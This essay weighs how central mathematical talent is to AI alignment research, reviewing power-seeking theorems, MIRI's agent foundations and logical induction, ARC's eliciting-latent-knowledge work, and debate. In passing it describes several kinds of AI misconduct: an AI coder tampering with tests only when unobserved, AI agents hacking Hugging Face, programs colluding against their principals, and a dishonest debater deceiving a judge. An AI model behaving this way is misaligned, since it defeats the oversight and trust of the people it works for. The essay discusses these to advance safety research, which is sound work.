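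In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the theorems don't support fears of an AI takeover, though without objecting to the mathematics. In the theorems' technical sense, an agent gains power whenever it gets into a better position to achieve its goals, even if its goal is to save the whales. Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad replies that they offered little argument for this, and that even a real preference for keeping options open need not be strong enough to cause a catastrophe.

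Thorstad's best example is about how to define a state. In the model, shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave. Suppose the designers replace it with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent only counts sheep in various ways. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can't leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of every set of options available elsewhere, and the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If real agents would behave like this, designers could easily remove the danger by replacing shutdown with Dreamland. But if real agents would see that the sheep-counting states are much the same, we can't predict much about their behaviour by counting states, and this is equally true when shutdown counts as only one state.

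A forum critic had earlier made a related point. The critic argued that if the description of each state also includes a log of everything the agent has done, the world becomes a tree with the same number of branches at every point. The world behaves exactly as before, but all its states have equal power when the rewards are independent random numbers. Both objections are to a choice somebody made before the proofs began, not to a mistake in a proof.

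Turner has become one of the harshest critics of this work. In the paper, he and his colleagues treated optimal policies as "a reasonable formalization" of highly intelligent agents. Forum critics objected that an optimal policy is more like a cheat sheet than a skill, though the two can look alike in very simple cases. Similarly, the optimal human for spreading genes would probably be born knowing an enormous amount, but that doesn't help predict what people do. Turner disagreed at the time, but later wrote that the objection was right and that ignoring it had been a serious error that made his work far less useful.

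He also changed his mind about rewards. In the theorems, the reward function is the agent's goal. Turner now thinks this misrepresents how developers train real systems, where a reward strengthens or weakens whatever produced the behaviour. A system trained with rewards need not want them. Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, blamed this confusion for the thousands of hours he had spent proving power-seeking theorems.

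Turner tried to repair the definitions. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, he and Tadepalli dropped the assumption that agents act optimally. They considered many kinds of decision-makers, including some that choose at random, and found that the important property was whether someone could redirect their choices by changing a goal or some other setting. Turner thought this version still made his mistake about rewards, but less badly, and had some chance of applying to real training. He still finds the theorems beautiful and thinks they reveal something interesting about systems that have an explicit goal inside them. Other people still defend the original idea as a good description of markets, games and computer security. When a colleague asked Turner about his regrets, he answered that the research was better than nothing, but he couldn't imagine anyone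 saying afterwards that alignment had succeeded because of it.

Turner's verdict may be too severe, but the proofs did not reveal the problems he later saw in his definitions. He had defined "power" carefully, but he came to regret his definitions of "intelligent agent" and "goal", which had seemed to need much less work.

### How could anyone check a definition?

Altair believes that people already have enough information about agents and only need to understand it. He compares his research questions to mathematical conjectures, whose truth already follows, or fails to follow, from the axioms and definitions. This comparison fits proving better than defining, because a conjecture is true or false only once somebody has fixed the definitions, and Altair has not yet fixed his.

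Altair doesn't think pure thought is enough for this. He says Archimedes could not have discovered the theory of computation, because a person needs experiences that point towards an idea such as a computing machine. But he thinks people in Charles Babbage's time could have discovered it without knowing anything about transistors. He believes he and his colleagues likewise have enough experience of agents.

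In a comment on the post, his critic asked how far the systems we care about are agents at all. Humans fit the description well in some ways and badly in others, and the critic thought that working out which ways was perhaps the most important problem for a theory of agency. It isn't obvious that armchair reflection can solve it. The critic also distinguished mathematics from philosophy, saying that everyone needs philosophy to make sense of what they observe. The critic thought mathematics was more seductive because it gives people a feeling of certainty that they aren't entitled to until they know that the model suits the problem.

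Altair replied that the critic had taken him too literally. By "experiments" he meant things like training a neural network, and he said he worries constantly about whether his assumptions match reality. He plans to apply his theory once it makes strong claims, but after more than three years it had not yet made any, and he would not be surprised if it took a few more years. He added that even more work is discarded before it becomes a theorem than after. This is a fair defence of his patience, but outsiders still can't tell whether he is progressing slowly or not at all.

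Another commenter compared agent foundations to string theory, whose critics complain that its subject matter is beyond the reach of experiment, and asked for testable predictions about current systems. One researcher replied with a prediction that had apparently held, which was that language models would be reasonably good at continuing sequences generated in the manner of Solomonoff induction, without special training. The researcher called the connection very loose and was looking for a better example. A writer who had earlier criticised the hope for a neat, physics-like theory of rationality commented that he now accepted something very close to it.

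The history of computation reflects better on pure mathematicians than Altair's account suggested. He had said that Turing was trying to understand computation so that people could build better computers. Readers corrected him, pointing out that Turing was working on a problem of David Hilbert's in pure mathematics, about whether a mechanical procedure could decide which mathematical statements are provable, and that the practical work came later. Altair accepted that he might have been wrong. So the definition that agent foundations researchers most often hold up as a model came from someone who needed it for a proof.

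Turing's definition also passed a test that didn't involve building anything. Alonzo Church had independently proposed a definition that looked completely different, and Turing showed that the two covered exactly the same functions. Such agreement is good evidence that both people have found something real. If several groups defined "agent" for different purposes and their definitions turned out to be equivalent, agent foundations would have similar evidence.

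### Does mathematical training teach this?

The sceptic in the discussion about entering the field had found that students of mathematics are given definitions and derive conclusions from them. The other participant cited the power-seeking paper as an example of the skill they had in mind. The sceptic agreed that defining "power" was a good example of formalisation, but not of studying mathematics.

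*Optimization Amplifies* praised mathematicians for insisting on proof, but a reader replied that this was closer to how programmers think. The reader argued that mathematics is about definitions, and that great mathematicians find powerful ones that make the proofs short. They often give a familiar word a meaning that looks quite unlike the old one. People had wondered about the nature of space for centuries before Felix Hausdorff defined a topological space, which is roughly a set of points with rules about which collections of points count as "open". The definition doesn't involve distance. The reader didn't know whether earlier people had meant this by "space", and didn't care, because the definition was so powerful that they should have meant it.

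Hausdorff is a counterexample to the claim that mathematicians only derive consequences from other people's definitions, but he was unusual, as are Grothendieck and Scholze. Most mathematicians work mostly with definitions they inherited, and a doctoral student can do excellent work without proposing a new definition that anyone else uses.

Definitions in alignment also have a different standard of success from definitions in mathematics. Hausdorff's definition could harmlessly leave out distance because mathematicians who need distances can use another definition. If researchers redefined "corrigible" so that the indifference theorem guaranteed it, the proof would be short, but the AI would still build disobedient helpers. A short proof is a sign that a definition is good for mathematics, but somebody still has to ask whether the result would satisfy the people who wanted a corrigible AI.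 Theorists who are comfortable with changing the meaning of words may be less inclined to ask.

Trying to write a formal definition may help even when the result is bad. In another forum exchange, one participant argued that people who understand a concept should be able to formalise it, so trying to do so tests whether they understand it as well as they think. On this view, a definition that looks premature has often already served as that test. The other participant largely agreed, but said that many of the most useful ideas in alignment, including deception, had no complete formal version, and that researchers could make progress on them anyway. Mathematicians are well equipped for this test because they can write a definition quickly and derive its consequences without mistakes. Once someone had thought of the helper, showing that indifference fails took mostly these skills.

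Nobody in these discussions had evidence about how to teach the rest. The sceptic guessed that some kinds of economic modelling might be good practice, because economists have to decide which parts of real behaviour to leave out. But the sceptic had never done any economic modelling. Someone else suggested compiling exercises in turning intuitions into definitions, and another participant strongly agreed.

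## Why do others hold that mathematical talent is central?

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that some mathematics helps with alignment. The stronger claim is that mathematical talent is central, meaning that the field can't succeed without a good deal of it and currently has too little. As *An extended rocket alignment analogy* points out, people trying to reach the Moon for the first time would find Newtonian mechanics very useful, but they would still have many other problems to solve. They would need both mechanics and fuel, so whether they should recruit physicists or chemists would depend on which they were short of.

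### What tests can't show

The AI programmer that tampers with its tests might stop whenever it can tell someone is watching. Its developers would then see no tampering in their experiments and learn little about what it does for customers. Even an AI that can't recognise a test may behave well only because it can't yet do anything worse. In both cases the developers have to infer how the system will behave in conditions they haven't tried, and they need a reason to trust that inference.

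Vanessa Kosoy thinks this reason has to come from theory. She supports experiments, but argues that without a theory researchers can't know what they can safely infer from the results. In *Math for AI safety*, the Cornell mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) gives an example. Two neural networks can fit the same training data through different internal mechanisms, and give different outputs for inputs unlike any in the data. Developers usually check a network on examples they kept out of training, but if those examples come from the same source as the training data, the check can't distinguish the two networks.

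In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, the British research agency ARIA argues that AI systems may exploit situations beyond human experience, so testing won't be reliable enough to certify them, and that mathematical proof is a critical but underexplored alternative. ARIA has built a funding area on this argument, with 15 projects on mathematical ways to verify, understand and control AI and budgets of up to £500,000.

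A proof of safety is still only as good as its definition of "safe". According to *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026), even a computer-checked proof shows only that the statement in the file is a theorem.

Yudkowsky made the case for theory in "The Rocket Alignment Problem", a fictional dialogue that MIRI published. It takes place in a world with aeroplanes but no calculus or theory of orbits. Alfonso expects anyone who cares about rocket safety to work with aeroplane engineers and test new fins. Beth agrees that fins matter, but worries that a rocket pointed at where the Moon appears in the sky may not end up there. Her institute studies simple, idealised questions instead, such as how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth for ever.

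A critic suggested that engineers would discover the problem for themselves once their spaceplanes reached orbit and heading straight for the Moon got them no closer. Another reader complained that the dialogue never explains why anyone must solve the problem in advance. The analogy depends on that being necessary. Engineers whose rocket misses the Moon can build another and try again, but Yudkowsky fears that people won't get a second try with a superintelligence. The analogy also gives Beth an unearned advantage, because every reader knows that Newton's theory exists and works. One of the dialogue's defenders said that it was meant only to make Yudkowsky's view clear, not to argue that alignment really resembles the rocket problem.

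### Is there a theory to find?

According to *Something like realism about rationality*, Richard Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018 for a mindset that he doubted. He compared momentum with evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can prove things about it. Fitness is just as important in biology, but no simple equation gives an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits, because it depends on the whole organism and its surroundings. Realists expect intelligence to be like momentum, while Ngo thought it was probably more like fitness, since human minds and neural networks are very messy.

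Kosoy replied that biologists do study evolution with mathematical models, and that fitness is well defined in terms of an organism's expected number of descendants. She also argued that a general theory can be simpler than a description of one example. A theory of planets, for instance, should be much simpler than a description of the Earth. Similarly, the human brain could be hopelessly complicated even if a fairly simple theory covered intelligent agents in general.

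Another commenter had once agreed with her, but Ngo's post caused a "crisis of faith". The commenter's example was multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The schoolbook method is short, but doubling the width of two square matrices means eight times as much work. A cleverer method takes about seven times as much, and later ones little more than five, but the faster methods are far more complicated. If better algorithms generally get more complicated, a theory of very capable minds may be complicated too. An opponent pointed out that the schoolbook method is good enough for anyone who only needs the work to grow as some fixed power of the width. So we might still be able to use a simple theory to work out roughly what a capable agent can do, even if it left out how the best agents do it.

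Others argued from the history of science. One commenter imagined two groups of early astronomers. The first insists that planets move in circles, while the second says that nature is too messy for any simple rule. The first group is wrong about circles, but its successors discover the right curves, and the second group has nothing to do next. Ngo answered that planets are an unusually favourable case, and that people studying what makes a start-up succeed can learn a lot from experiments but may waste years on elegant equations with unjustified assumptions.

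Ngo has since moved to something close to realism, but that doesn't show that a theory of intelligence would help with alignment. One sceptic in the earlier discussion listed three things that a supporter of MIRI's research apparently had to believe: that people can learn more about ideal rationality, that this will help them build AI they understand better, and that it will happen soon enough to affect real systems. An agent foundations researcher accepted the first, somewhat accepted the second and rejected the third. The researcher was acting out of something closer to desperation, because AI built in the usual way seemed so likely to go wrong. Anyone who argues that mathematicians should be central to alignment needs a good reason to believe the third claim as well.

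### Deep learning advanced by experiment

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, surveyed alignment research in 2023 and was unimpressed by its theorists. He observed that nearly all progress in deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had come from experiments, often guided by "dumb hacks and intuitions". He expected progress in alignment to come the same way. He was sceptical even of Paul Christiano, whom he called the most respected alignment researcher in most circles, because Christiano's research at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had become so mathematical.

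This is the most serious objection to the case for mathematicians, partly because Aschenbrenner accepted much of the worry about testing. The usual training method at the time relied on people rating a model's answers, and he thought it would fail once people could no longer judge them. He wanted researchers to think hard about which methods might work without human judges and then try them on current models, but he didn't conclude that the field needed a general theory. His example was a method for detecting whether a model is being honest without anyone labeling the right answers. There were perhaps 300 alignment researchers, compared with 100,000 in machine learning as a whole, and he most wanted to recruit excellent machine-learning researchers.

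Kosoy had already offered an explanation of deep learning's success. In a conversation about whether AI risk requires mathematical theory, she joked that she had made a sandwich that morning without any. Her colleague Rohin asked why she trusted herself with a new arrangement of ingredients but didn't trust informal arguments about AI. She replied that people evolved to handle tasks like making sandwiches, that a good sandwich depends on human tastes, which cooks already understand, and that a bad one does little harm. Deep learning is unfamiliar and has little to do with human tastes, but failed software experiments also do little harm, so engineers could make thousands of mistakes. They can't safely make many with a dangerous AI, and mathematics helps people reach reliable conclusions from less data.

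This is a good explanation of why deep learning needed so little theory. It is a less convincing answer to Aschenbrenner, because he proposed making the mistakes on current models, where they still do fairly little harm. Kosoy's argument works only if experiments on today's models will mislead people about later ones in ways that further experiments can't reveal. Even then, the danger of trial and error wouldn't guarantee that anyone could find a theory in time. Kosoy herself was only "marginally confident" in her account of why mathematics works, and doubted that precise numerical predictions, one of the usual advantages of mathematics, would matter much for alignment.

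A mathematician who works on other parts of AI safety has suggested a compromise. On this view, alignment problems will come in waves, and solving one only gives researchers a chance to face the next. Experiments and intuition may be enough for the first few. But physicists had to rely on abstract mathematics when they reached scales where their intuitions failed, and alignment researchers may have to do the same, so they would be foolish to have no theory by the fourth wave.

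An incident from July 2026 gives some support to both sides. Hundreds of AI agents took part in hacking the website Hugging Face, and Levine notes that the investigators relied on transcripts in which the agents reasoned in readable text. The investigators didn't need a theory of agency to use these transcripts. But Levine also warns that newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down, which would leave future investigators with much less to read.

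### Can theorists help the experimenters?

David Manheim, also writing in 2023, defended mathematical safety research by arguing that many experimental projects investigate problems that foundational researchers identified years earlier. His argument doesn't depend on experiments failing. When a reader complained that he had given no examples, Manheim offered two. One was mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers study how a trained network works internally, partly because they worry that future systems will deceive people. The other was goal misgeneralisation, where a system remains capable in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. He regarded this as a case of Goodhart's law, roughly that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.

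The reader objected that interpretability is machine-learning research, and that the early work on deception and Goodhart's law was conceptual and mostly not mathematical. Manheim replied that the reader was defining "mathematical" too narrowly, but that he didn't mind if people called the work "foundational conceptual research" instead. He concedes a lot by accepting that label, because if the valuable part was noticing the problem and describing it in prose, the examples support recruiting people who are good at noticing problems, whether or not they are mathematicians.

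Manheim also mentioned quantilizers, which are a better example of how mathematics can help. A quantilizer chooses at random from, say, the top-scoring 1% of actions that a person might have taken, rather than choosing the highest-scoring one. If people would choose a disastrous action one time in a million, the quantilizer will do so at most one time in ten thousand, because restricting the choice to the top 1% can multiply a probability by at most 100. This guarantee is only reassuring if people rarely choose disastrous actions.

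Manheim also argued that many people who could do mathematical safety research wouldn't be equally good at training neural networks, so funding them takes little away from experiments. One commenter added that theorists are cheap to fund because they don't need large computers. Manheim expected their work to do little to make AI more capable, but another commenter had kept several ideas private for over a year because they seemed useful for building more capable AI.

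Time may be a bigger problem. According to Manheim, Yudkowsky himself had come to think that powerful AI would arrive too soon for agent foundations to have much effect. Manheim thought this conclusion premature, because laws and careful oversight might give researchers another decade or two, and the methods that work on the first human-level systems might not work on much more capable ones. These are good reasons to fund some mathematicians even if their chance of success is small. But mathematical talent would be central only if experimenters were stuck and a mathematician could help them, and Manheim gives no examples of this.

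### Problems that a mathematician can start on

Levine's invitation makes the more modest claim that preventing harm from AI is "in part" a mathematical problem, and he leaves the question of what AI ought to do to philosophy, ethics, economics and politics. He surveys several fields of mathematics, explains why each matters for safety, and sets open problems that a mathematician can attempt with no experience of AI safety. Andrew Critch had tried something similar in *Abstract open problems in AI alignment, v.0.1* (2016), but he went straight to the problems without arguing for their relevance.

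One of Levine's problems comes from a video game. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin always placed at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent kept running to the right. It had learned to move right rather than to reach the coin, and nothing in its training had distinguished the two. Levine reduces the game to a line and asks how likely a small network is to learn the wrong rule if the coin moves in some fraction of the training games.

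An invented example shows how the answer can depend on a detail that seems harmless. Suppose the agent sees two numbers: the coin's distance to its right (negative if the coin is to its left) and a constant k that never changes. It multiplies each by a weight, adds the results, and moves right if the total is positive. In training, the coin is always at least one step to the right. After enough training by the standard method, the weights settle into the ratio 1 to k, whatever they were at the start, so the agent in effect computes the distance plus k². Now put the coin two steps to the left:

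| Constant k | Distance + k² | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 + 1 = −1 | Moves left and reaches the coin |
| 3 | −2 + 9 = 7 | Moves right and misses it |

Both agents performed perfectly in training. Levine reports that for linear rules like this one, mathematicians can already prove that the encoding of the input determines the outcome. For ordinary networks of finite size, the question is open, even with only two neurons in the hidden layer and a coin that never moves in training. A solution would be a start on predicting which goal a given kind of training produces, though it alone wouldn't show what a large language model has learned.

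Another problem concerns programs that can read each other's source code. They are playing a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. A program called FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots seem to be stuck, since each is waiting for a proof about the other. Yet they cooperate, for the following reason:

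- Let φ be the statement "both FairBots cooperate".
- If there is a proof of φ, each FairBot will find it and cooperate, so φ will be true.
- The formal system in which they search can itself prove this "if".
- By Löb's theorem, any such system that proves "if φ is provable, then φ" also proves φ.

So the proof exists, and both programs find it. But real programs can't search forever, so Levine wants to know how long a proof they would have to look for. An explicit answer would show whether the trick is practical. He points out that AI agents could also use this kind of transparency to collude against the people they work for.

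Solving another problem would help people who study the inside of real networks. A network seems to store more concepts than it has dimensions, probably by giving each one a direction that is not quite perpendicular to the others. If five concepts have directions 72 degrees apart in a plane, and two neighbouring ones are both active with a value of 1, a reading of the first will be about 1.31 because their directions partly overlap. Researchers try to recover the directions with a sparse autoencoder, and Levine asks when it will find the true ones and when it will merge two concepts that often occur together. A researcher looking for signs of deception would want to know whether a recovered direction represents one concept or two.

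Language models drafted much of the wider public collection from which these problems come. In July 2026 Claude Fable 5 wrote about 200 pages of open problems in one night. Levine then asked another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to check whether each problem was open, precisely stated and plausibly relevant to AI safety, and those that passed became the start of the collection. Sol also found a gap in Critch's published proof of a version of Löb's theorem for searches of limited length. Critch corrected the theorem's assumptions, and other researchers have since checked the proof of a related version by computer.

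Mathematicians can check in the usual way whether a problem is open and well stated. Relevance is harder to judge, and a language model did the first round of judging. The problems may also distract people because they are fun to solve. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes the mathematician Xiaoyu He, who argues that many unsolved safety problems are "substantively mathematical" but also says that his colleagues cope with heavy subjects by turning to "enticing little puzzles". In a recent forum thread, someone amended the old MIRI slogan to say that alignment may look like a mathematics problem but is more of a philosophical and conceptual one. Levine's collection shows that mathematicians have plenty to work on. It would also show that their talent is central if developers needed the answers to make an AI safe, but it isn't clear that any alignment plan needs a theorem that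 nobody has proved.

### The comparison with the Second World War

alkjash's FAQ for mathematicians compares AI safety to the Second World War, when mathematicians contributed to the atomic bomb, codebreaking, ballistics, operations research and game theory. In alkjash's view, mathematicians today have a similar choice of problems. They could study how several powerful AIs would bargain with each other, or how inspectors could tell whether anyone was secretly training a new model during an international pause. The FAQ is one person's view. LessWrong, the forum to which alkjash submitted it, rejected it automatically under a rule against text written with AI help, so it didn't get the usual argument in the comments.

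Codebreaking is probably the best example for this view. In 1932 the Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski used the theory of permutations to work out the wiring of the German army's Enigma machine. Someone without mathematical training probably couldn't have done it. But he also had documents that a German official had sold to French intelligence, and he could tell when he was right because the messages turned into readable German. Most alignment problems don't offer such a clear sign of success. The comparison fits better for tasks like monitoring computer chips, where inspectors can test a monitoring method by setting up a secret training run and checking whether the method detects it.

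alkjash also makes a bolder claim. Now that language models can do the routine calculations, people mainly contribute research taste, the ability to judge which questions and approaches are worth pursuing before the results are in, and alkjash thinks that nobody has better taste than mathematicians. If this were true of taste in alignment problems, mathematical talent would be central even if computers proved all the theorems. But the FAQ gives no evidence that taste formed in pure mathematics carries over, and Turner had enough of it to find his power-seeking theorems beautiful long before he decided that they rested on the wrong definitions.

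## What has mathematically trained work on alignment produced so far?

One way to judge a piece of research is by whether anyone built or checked an AI system differently because of it or, failing that, whether researchers outside the original group started using its concepts in their own work. This test puts theory meant for systems that don't exist yet at a disadvantage, since a theory that fails it today may pass in twenty years. But people who disagree about almost everything else in alignment can mostly agree on which research passes.

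Five bodies of work by people with strong mathematical training have gone far enough to test in this way. They aren't a fair sample, because the mathematicians chose problems they liked and funders chose the mathematicians who looked promising. No comparable group with a different training attempted the same problems. People also write up their successes far more often than the ideas they dropped. So we can't conclude from a failure here that mathematicians were the wrong people for the job, or from a success that others would have missed the idea.

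### MIRI and the theory of ideal reasoning

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out the agenda that MIRI's mathematicians worked on for the next decade. Its central topics were how an agent should model a world that contains the agent itself, make decisions, and handle uncertainty about mathematics, and how it could trust a successor too clever for it to simulate. Nobody knew how engineers would build advanced AI, so MIRI concentrated on the basic concepts that seemed most likely to be useful whatever the design.

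The people who did this work had varied training. MIRI's *Our Team* lists Garrabrant's doctorate, Benya Fallenstein's bachelor's degree in mathematics from Vienna, and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's unfinished doctorate in logic at Berkeley. Soares had been a software engineer at Google. Critch has a Berkeley doctorate in mathematics, according to SCAI's *Dr Andrew Critch*, and once traded stocks by algorithm.

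MIRI's best-known theorem concerns uncertainty about mathematics. Ordinary probability theory can't represent this uncertainty, because it describes only reasoners who have already done all possible mathematics. For example, a sensible person who hasn't calculated the 87,653rd digit of π will say that the chance of it being a 7 is about one in ten. But probability theory requires a reasoner to be at least as sure of a consequence as of whatever implies it. If the digit is a 7, this follows from the rules of arithmetic, so the reasoner would have to be as sure of it as they are that 1 + 1 = 2.

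Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, got round this by treating probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if false. A reasoner who thinks a statement has a 10% chance of being true must buy and sell shares in it at 10 cents. In the background, a theorem prover slowly works out which statements are true. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits against it while risking only a limited amount.

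To see what this requires, imagine how a trader would take money from a bad reasoner:

- The reasoner charges 30 cents for a share in "the nth digit of π is a 7", for every large n. The trader sells one share for each digit and pays out a dollar about one time in ten, so he gains about 20 cents a share for ever. If no fast method predicts the digits, the price has to settle near 10 cents.
- A program will output a single number. The reasoner charges 60 cents for "the output is 0" and 60 cents for "the output is 1". The trader sells both, collects $1.20, and pays out at most $1 without knowing the answer.
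- The price of some statement swings up and down for ever. The trader buys when it is low and sells when it is high.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can avoid all such losses. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the work, lists twelve properties that a good reasoner of this kind ought to have, most of which philosophers and logicians had proposed over the decades. The researchers designed logical inductors to have just two of these properties, and the other ten followed. The two were that a computer can run the method and that nobody can exploit it in practice. Mathematicians admire this sort of definition, in which a short condition implies nearly everything people had wanted.

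No one has built an AI with logical induction, and its inventors didn't expect anyone to. Garrabrant and colleagues called their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses its resources inefficiently, doesn't select which questions to work on, and may take unimaginably long to show its good properties. *Scrying, Modeling, and Nerdsnipe* classes logical induction as scrying, like the work on Löb's theorem, and raises the possibility that the theory could describe scrying itself.

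MIRI's mathematics hasn't changed how anyone builds AI, but it gave other researchers some concepts. The most successful is probably corrigibility, the property the shutdown-button model was meant to capture. Researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere took it up. In the discussion under *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a MIRI employee, who is not a neutral judge, went further and called the Agent Foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. A grant-maker who reviewed the agenda in 2017 gave it about a 10% chance of being very helpful, after his colleagues had spent more than a hundred hours working on the case for it. He had found no example of such a theory helping anyone design or repair a real AI system. One early contributor, whose result on cooperating programs other researchers built on, now says that agent foundations has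 little connection with the AIs being developed and is "only" an extremely enjoyable field of mathematics and philosophy.

The programme that MIRI declared a failure was a more engineering-heavy one that followed its mathematical work, though people sometimes confuse the two. Malo Bourgon explains in *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* (2024) that the institute concentrated on agent foundations from 2013, then moved its main effort to the later programme in 2017. That programme, which MIRI kept mostly private, sought a way to build AI that didn't depend on the usual methods of machine learning. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope to keep working on it. He didn't know whether to blame their execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory, and outsiders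 can't tell either because so little of the work is public. The same update praised two pieces of published mathematics from that year, one of them Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism.

MIRI's mathematical programme ended in June 2024, when the Agent Foundations team left to continue as independent researchers. AI was advancing so fast that Soares and Yudkowsky doubted the work would produce significant results soon enough, though they still praised it as a real attempt at one of humanity's most important problems (MIRI, 2024). A commenter under *MIRI's June 2024 newsletter* (2024) found the decision surprising because MIRI now wanted governments to halt the development of superintelligence, and the commenter thought the point of a halt was to gain time for this sort of research.

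By December 2025, MIRI had about seven people working on communications and a team working on governance, and was doing only a small amount of technical alignment research (MIRI, 2025). Money wasn't the obvious obstacle to doing more of this research, since MIRI reported in *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) that it had roughly tripled its reserves.

A researcher whom MIRI once supported thinks its pessimism did some damage, because when MIRI gave up, many people concluded that the whole approach had failed. The researcher credits MIRI with real progress, but thinks it paid too little attention to earlier research and was poorly organised and something of an echo chamber. If that's right, some of the disappointment had causes unrelated to mathematics.

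### ARC and what a model knows

Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, studied mathematics at MIT and earned a doctorate in theoretical computer science at Berkeley. In December 2021 he, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu published *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which is about how to get a model to report what it knows when people can't check the answer.

In a thought experiment, an AI guards a diamond in a vault while its owners watch through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and tapes a photograph of it over the lens. The owners still see a diamond on the screen, but the AI's internal state may represent the theft, because the AI predicts what happens in the vault. The owners want a "reporter", a second component that reads this internal state and answers "Is the diamond still there?"

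The owners can train the reporter on cases where they know the answer, but two very different reporters would get all these cases right. One translates what the AI knows, while the other gives the answer that a person watching the screen would believe. Their answers differ only when the screen misleads the person, and in those cases the owners don't have a correct answer to train on. The same problem arose in training the video-game agent that missed the coin.

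ARC offered prizes for training methods that would reliably produce the first reporter. To test a suggestion, ARC tried to imagine a way the AI could develop that would make the method produce the wrong one. Under the rules in ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC could post such a counterexample in the comments, and every later entry had to deal with it and all the earlier ones. This gave people unusually fast feedback for conceptual work, although ARC admitted that the rules weren't "fully precise" and that the final decision was at its discretion.

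ARC's contest received 197 proposals, none of which solved the problem. ARC awarded 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. A member of ARC's board, who wasn't eligible, spent a total of 20 to 30 hours on proposals that would have won $15,000. He didn't think he had made real progress on alignment, but he now understood the problem well enough to quibble with how ARC had stated it.

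Researchers have taken up the problem of eliciting latent knowledge more widely than any of the proposed solutions. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. They then trained simple classifiers to read the correct answer from the model's internal activity. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between the model's truthful and untruthful behaviour, and 75% on questions harder than those used in training. This is encouraging, but the experimenters had planted the mistakes and knew the right answers, which the owners of the vault don't know.

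ARC itself moved towards mathematics. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Christiano, Eric Neyman and Xu study a kind of reasoning that mathematicians use all the time but have never made precise. They make an estimate by assuming independence, then revise it whenever someone points out a connection. Take twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two. Near a large number n, roughly one number in every ln n is prime. If being prime were independent for n and n + 2, there would be about 6,250 such pairs below a million. In fact there are 8,169. The biggest reason for the error is that every prime after 2 is odd, so if n is one of these primes, n + 2 is also odd and more likely to be prime than an average number. Correcting for this and for divisibility by the other primes raises the estimate to about 8,250. The reasoning works, but it isn't a proof, and nobody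 has proved even that there are infinitely many twin primes.

ARC would like a general method for doing this with neural networks. Suppose a model does something catastrophic once in a billion uses. Its developers could run ten million tests and probably never see it. Proving that it can't happen isn't feasible for a large network. The developers might still be able to estimate the chance with a good heuristic argument, by first assuming that the network's parts behave independently and then adding the connections that matter. The same kind of argument might help with the diamond. If ARC could explain why the screen normally shows a diamond, it could raise an alarm whenever the screen showed one for some other reason.

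In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested several ways of estimating such probabilities in small language models. Hilton, who has a doctorate in mathematics, had won prizes in the contest before he joined ARC. All the methods beat ordinary random sampling, but those that searched for inputs likely to produce the rare output did better than those closer to ARC's theory, which extrapolated from the network's internal activity. By late 2025 ARC had narrowed its aim to predicting a network's average behaviour from its weights at least as accurately as random sampling would with the same amount of computing. That is a much better target than "explain the network", because anyone can check whether a method hits it. ARC's framing has given experimenters a research topic, but its heuristic arguments haven't yet led to a tool that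 a developer would use.

### Debate

*AI Safety via Debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposed a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two copies of a model argue for different answers, and a person decides which made the better case. The method relies on the fact that many people can tell who has lost an argument about a technical question even when they can't tell who is right. Christiano was the only complexity theorist of the three. Irving has a doctorate in computer science and had worked on simulation for films, and Amodei's doctorate is in physics.

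The idea nevertheless comes from complexity theory. In a game like chess with a fixed limit on the number of moves, the judge can't examine every line of play to find out whether White can force a win. But if one debater says yes and the other says no, the judge can make them play it out. If White can force a win, the first debater always has a good move available, and the judge only has to look at the final position of that one game.

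Complexity theorists have a precise version of this. A judge with limited time who hears from one adviser can settle only questions whose answers come with a short, checkable proof, a class called NP. With two debaters who play perfectly, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Researchers believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

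Perfect play is a big assumption. In trials with people at OpenAI, Elizabeth Barnes and Christiano found in 2020 that a dishonest debater could break a false claim into many plausible steps. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was wrong but couldn't find the bad step. If one step in a hundred is false, an honest debater who objects to a step at random will be wrong 99% of the time and will look dishonest.

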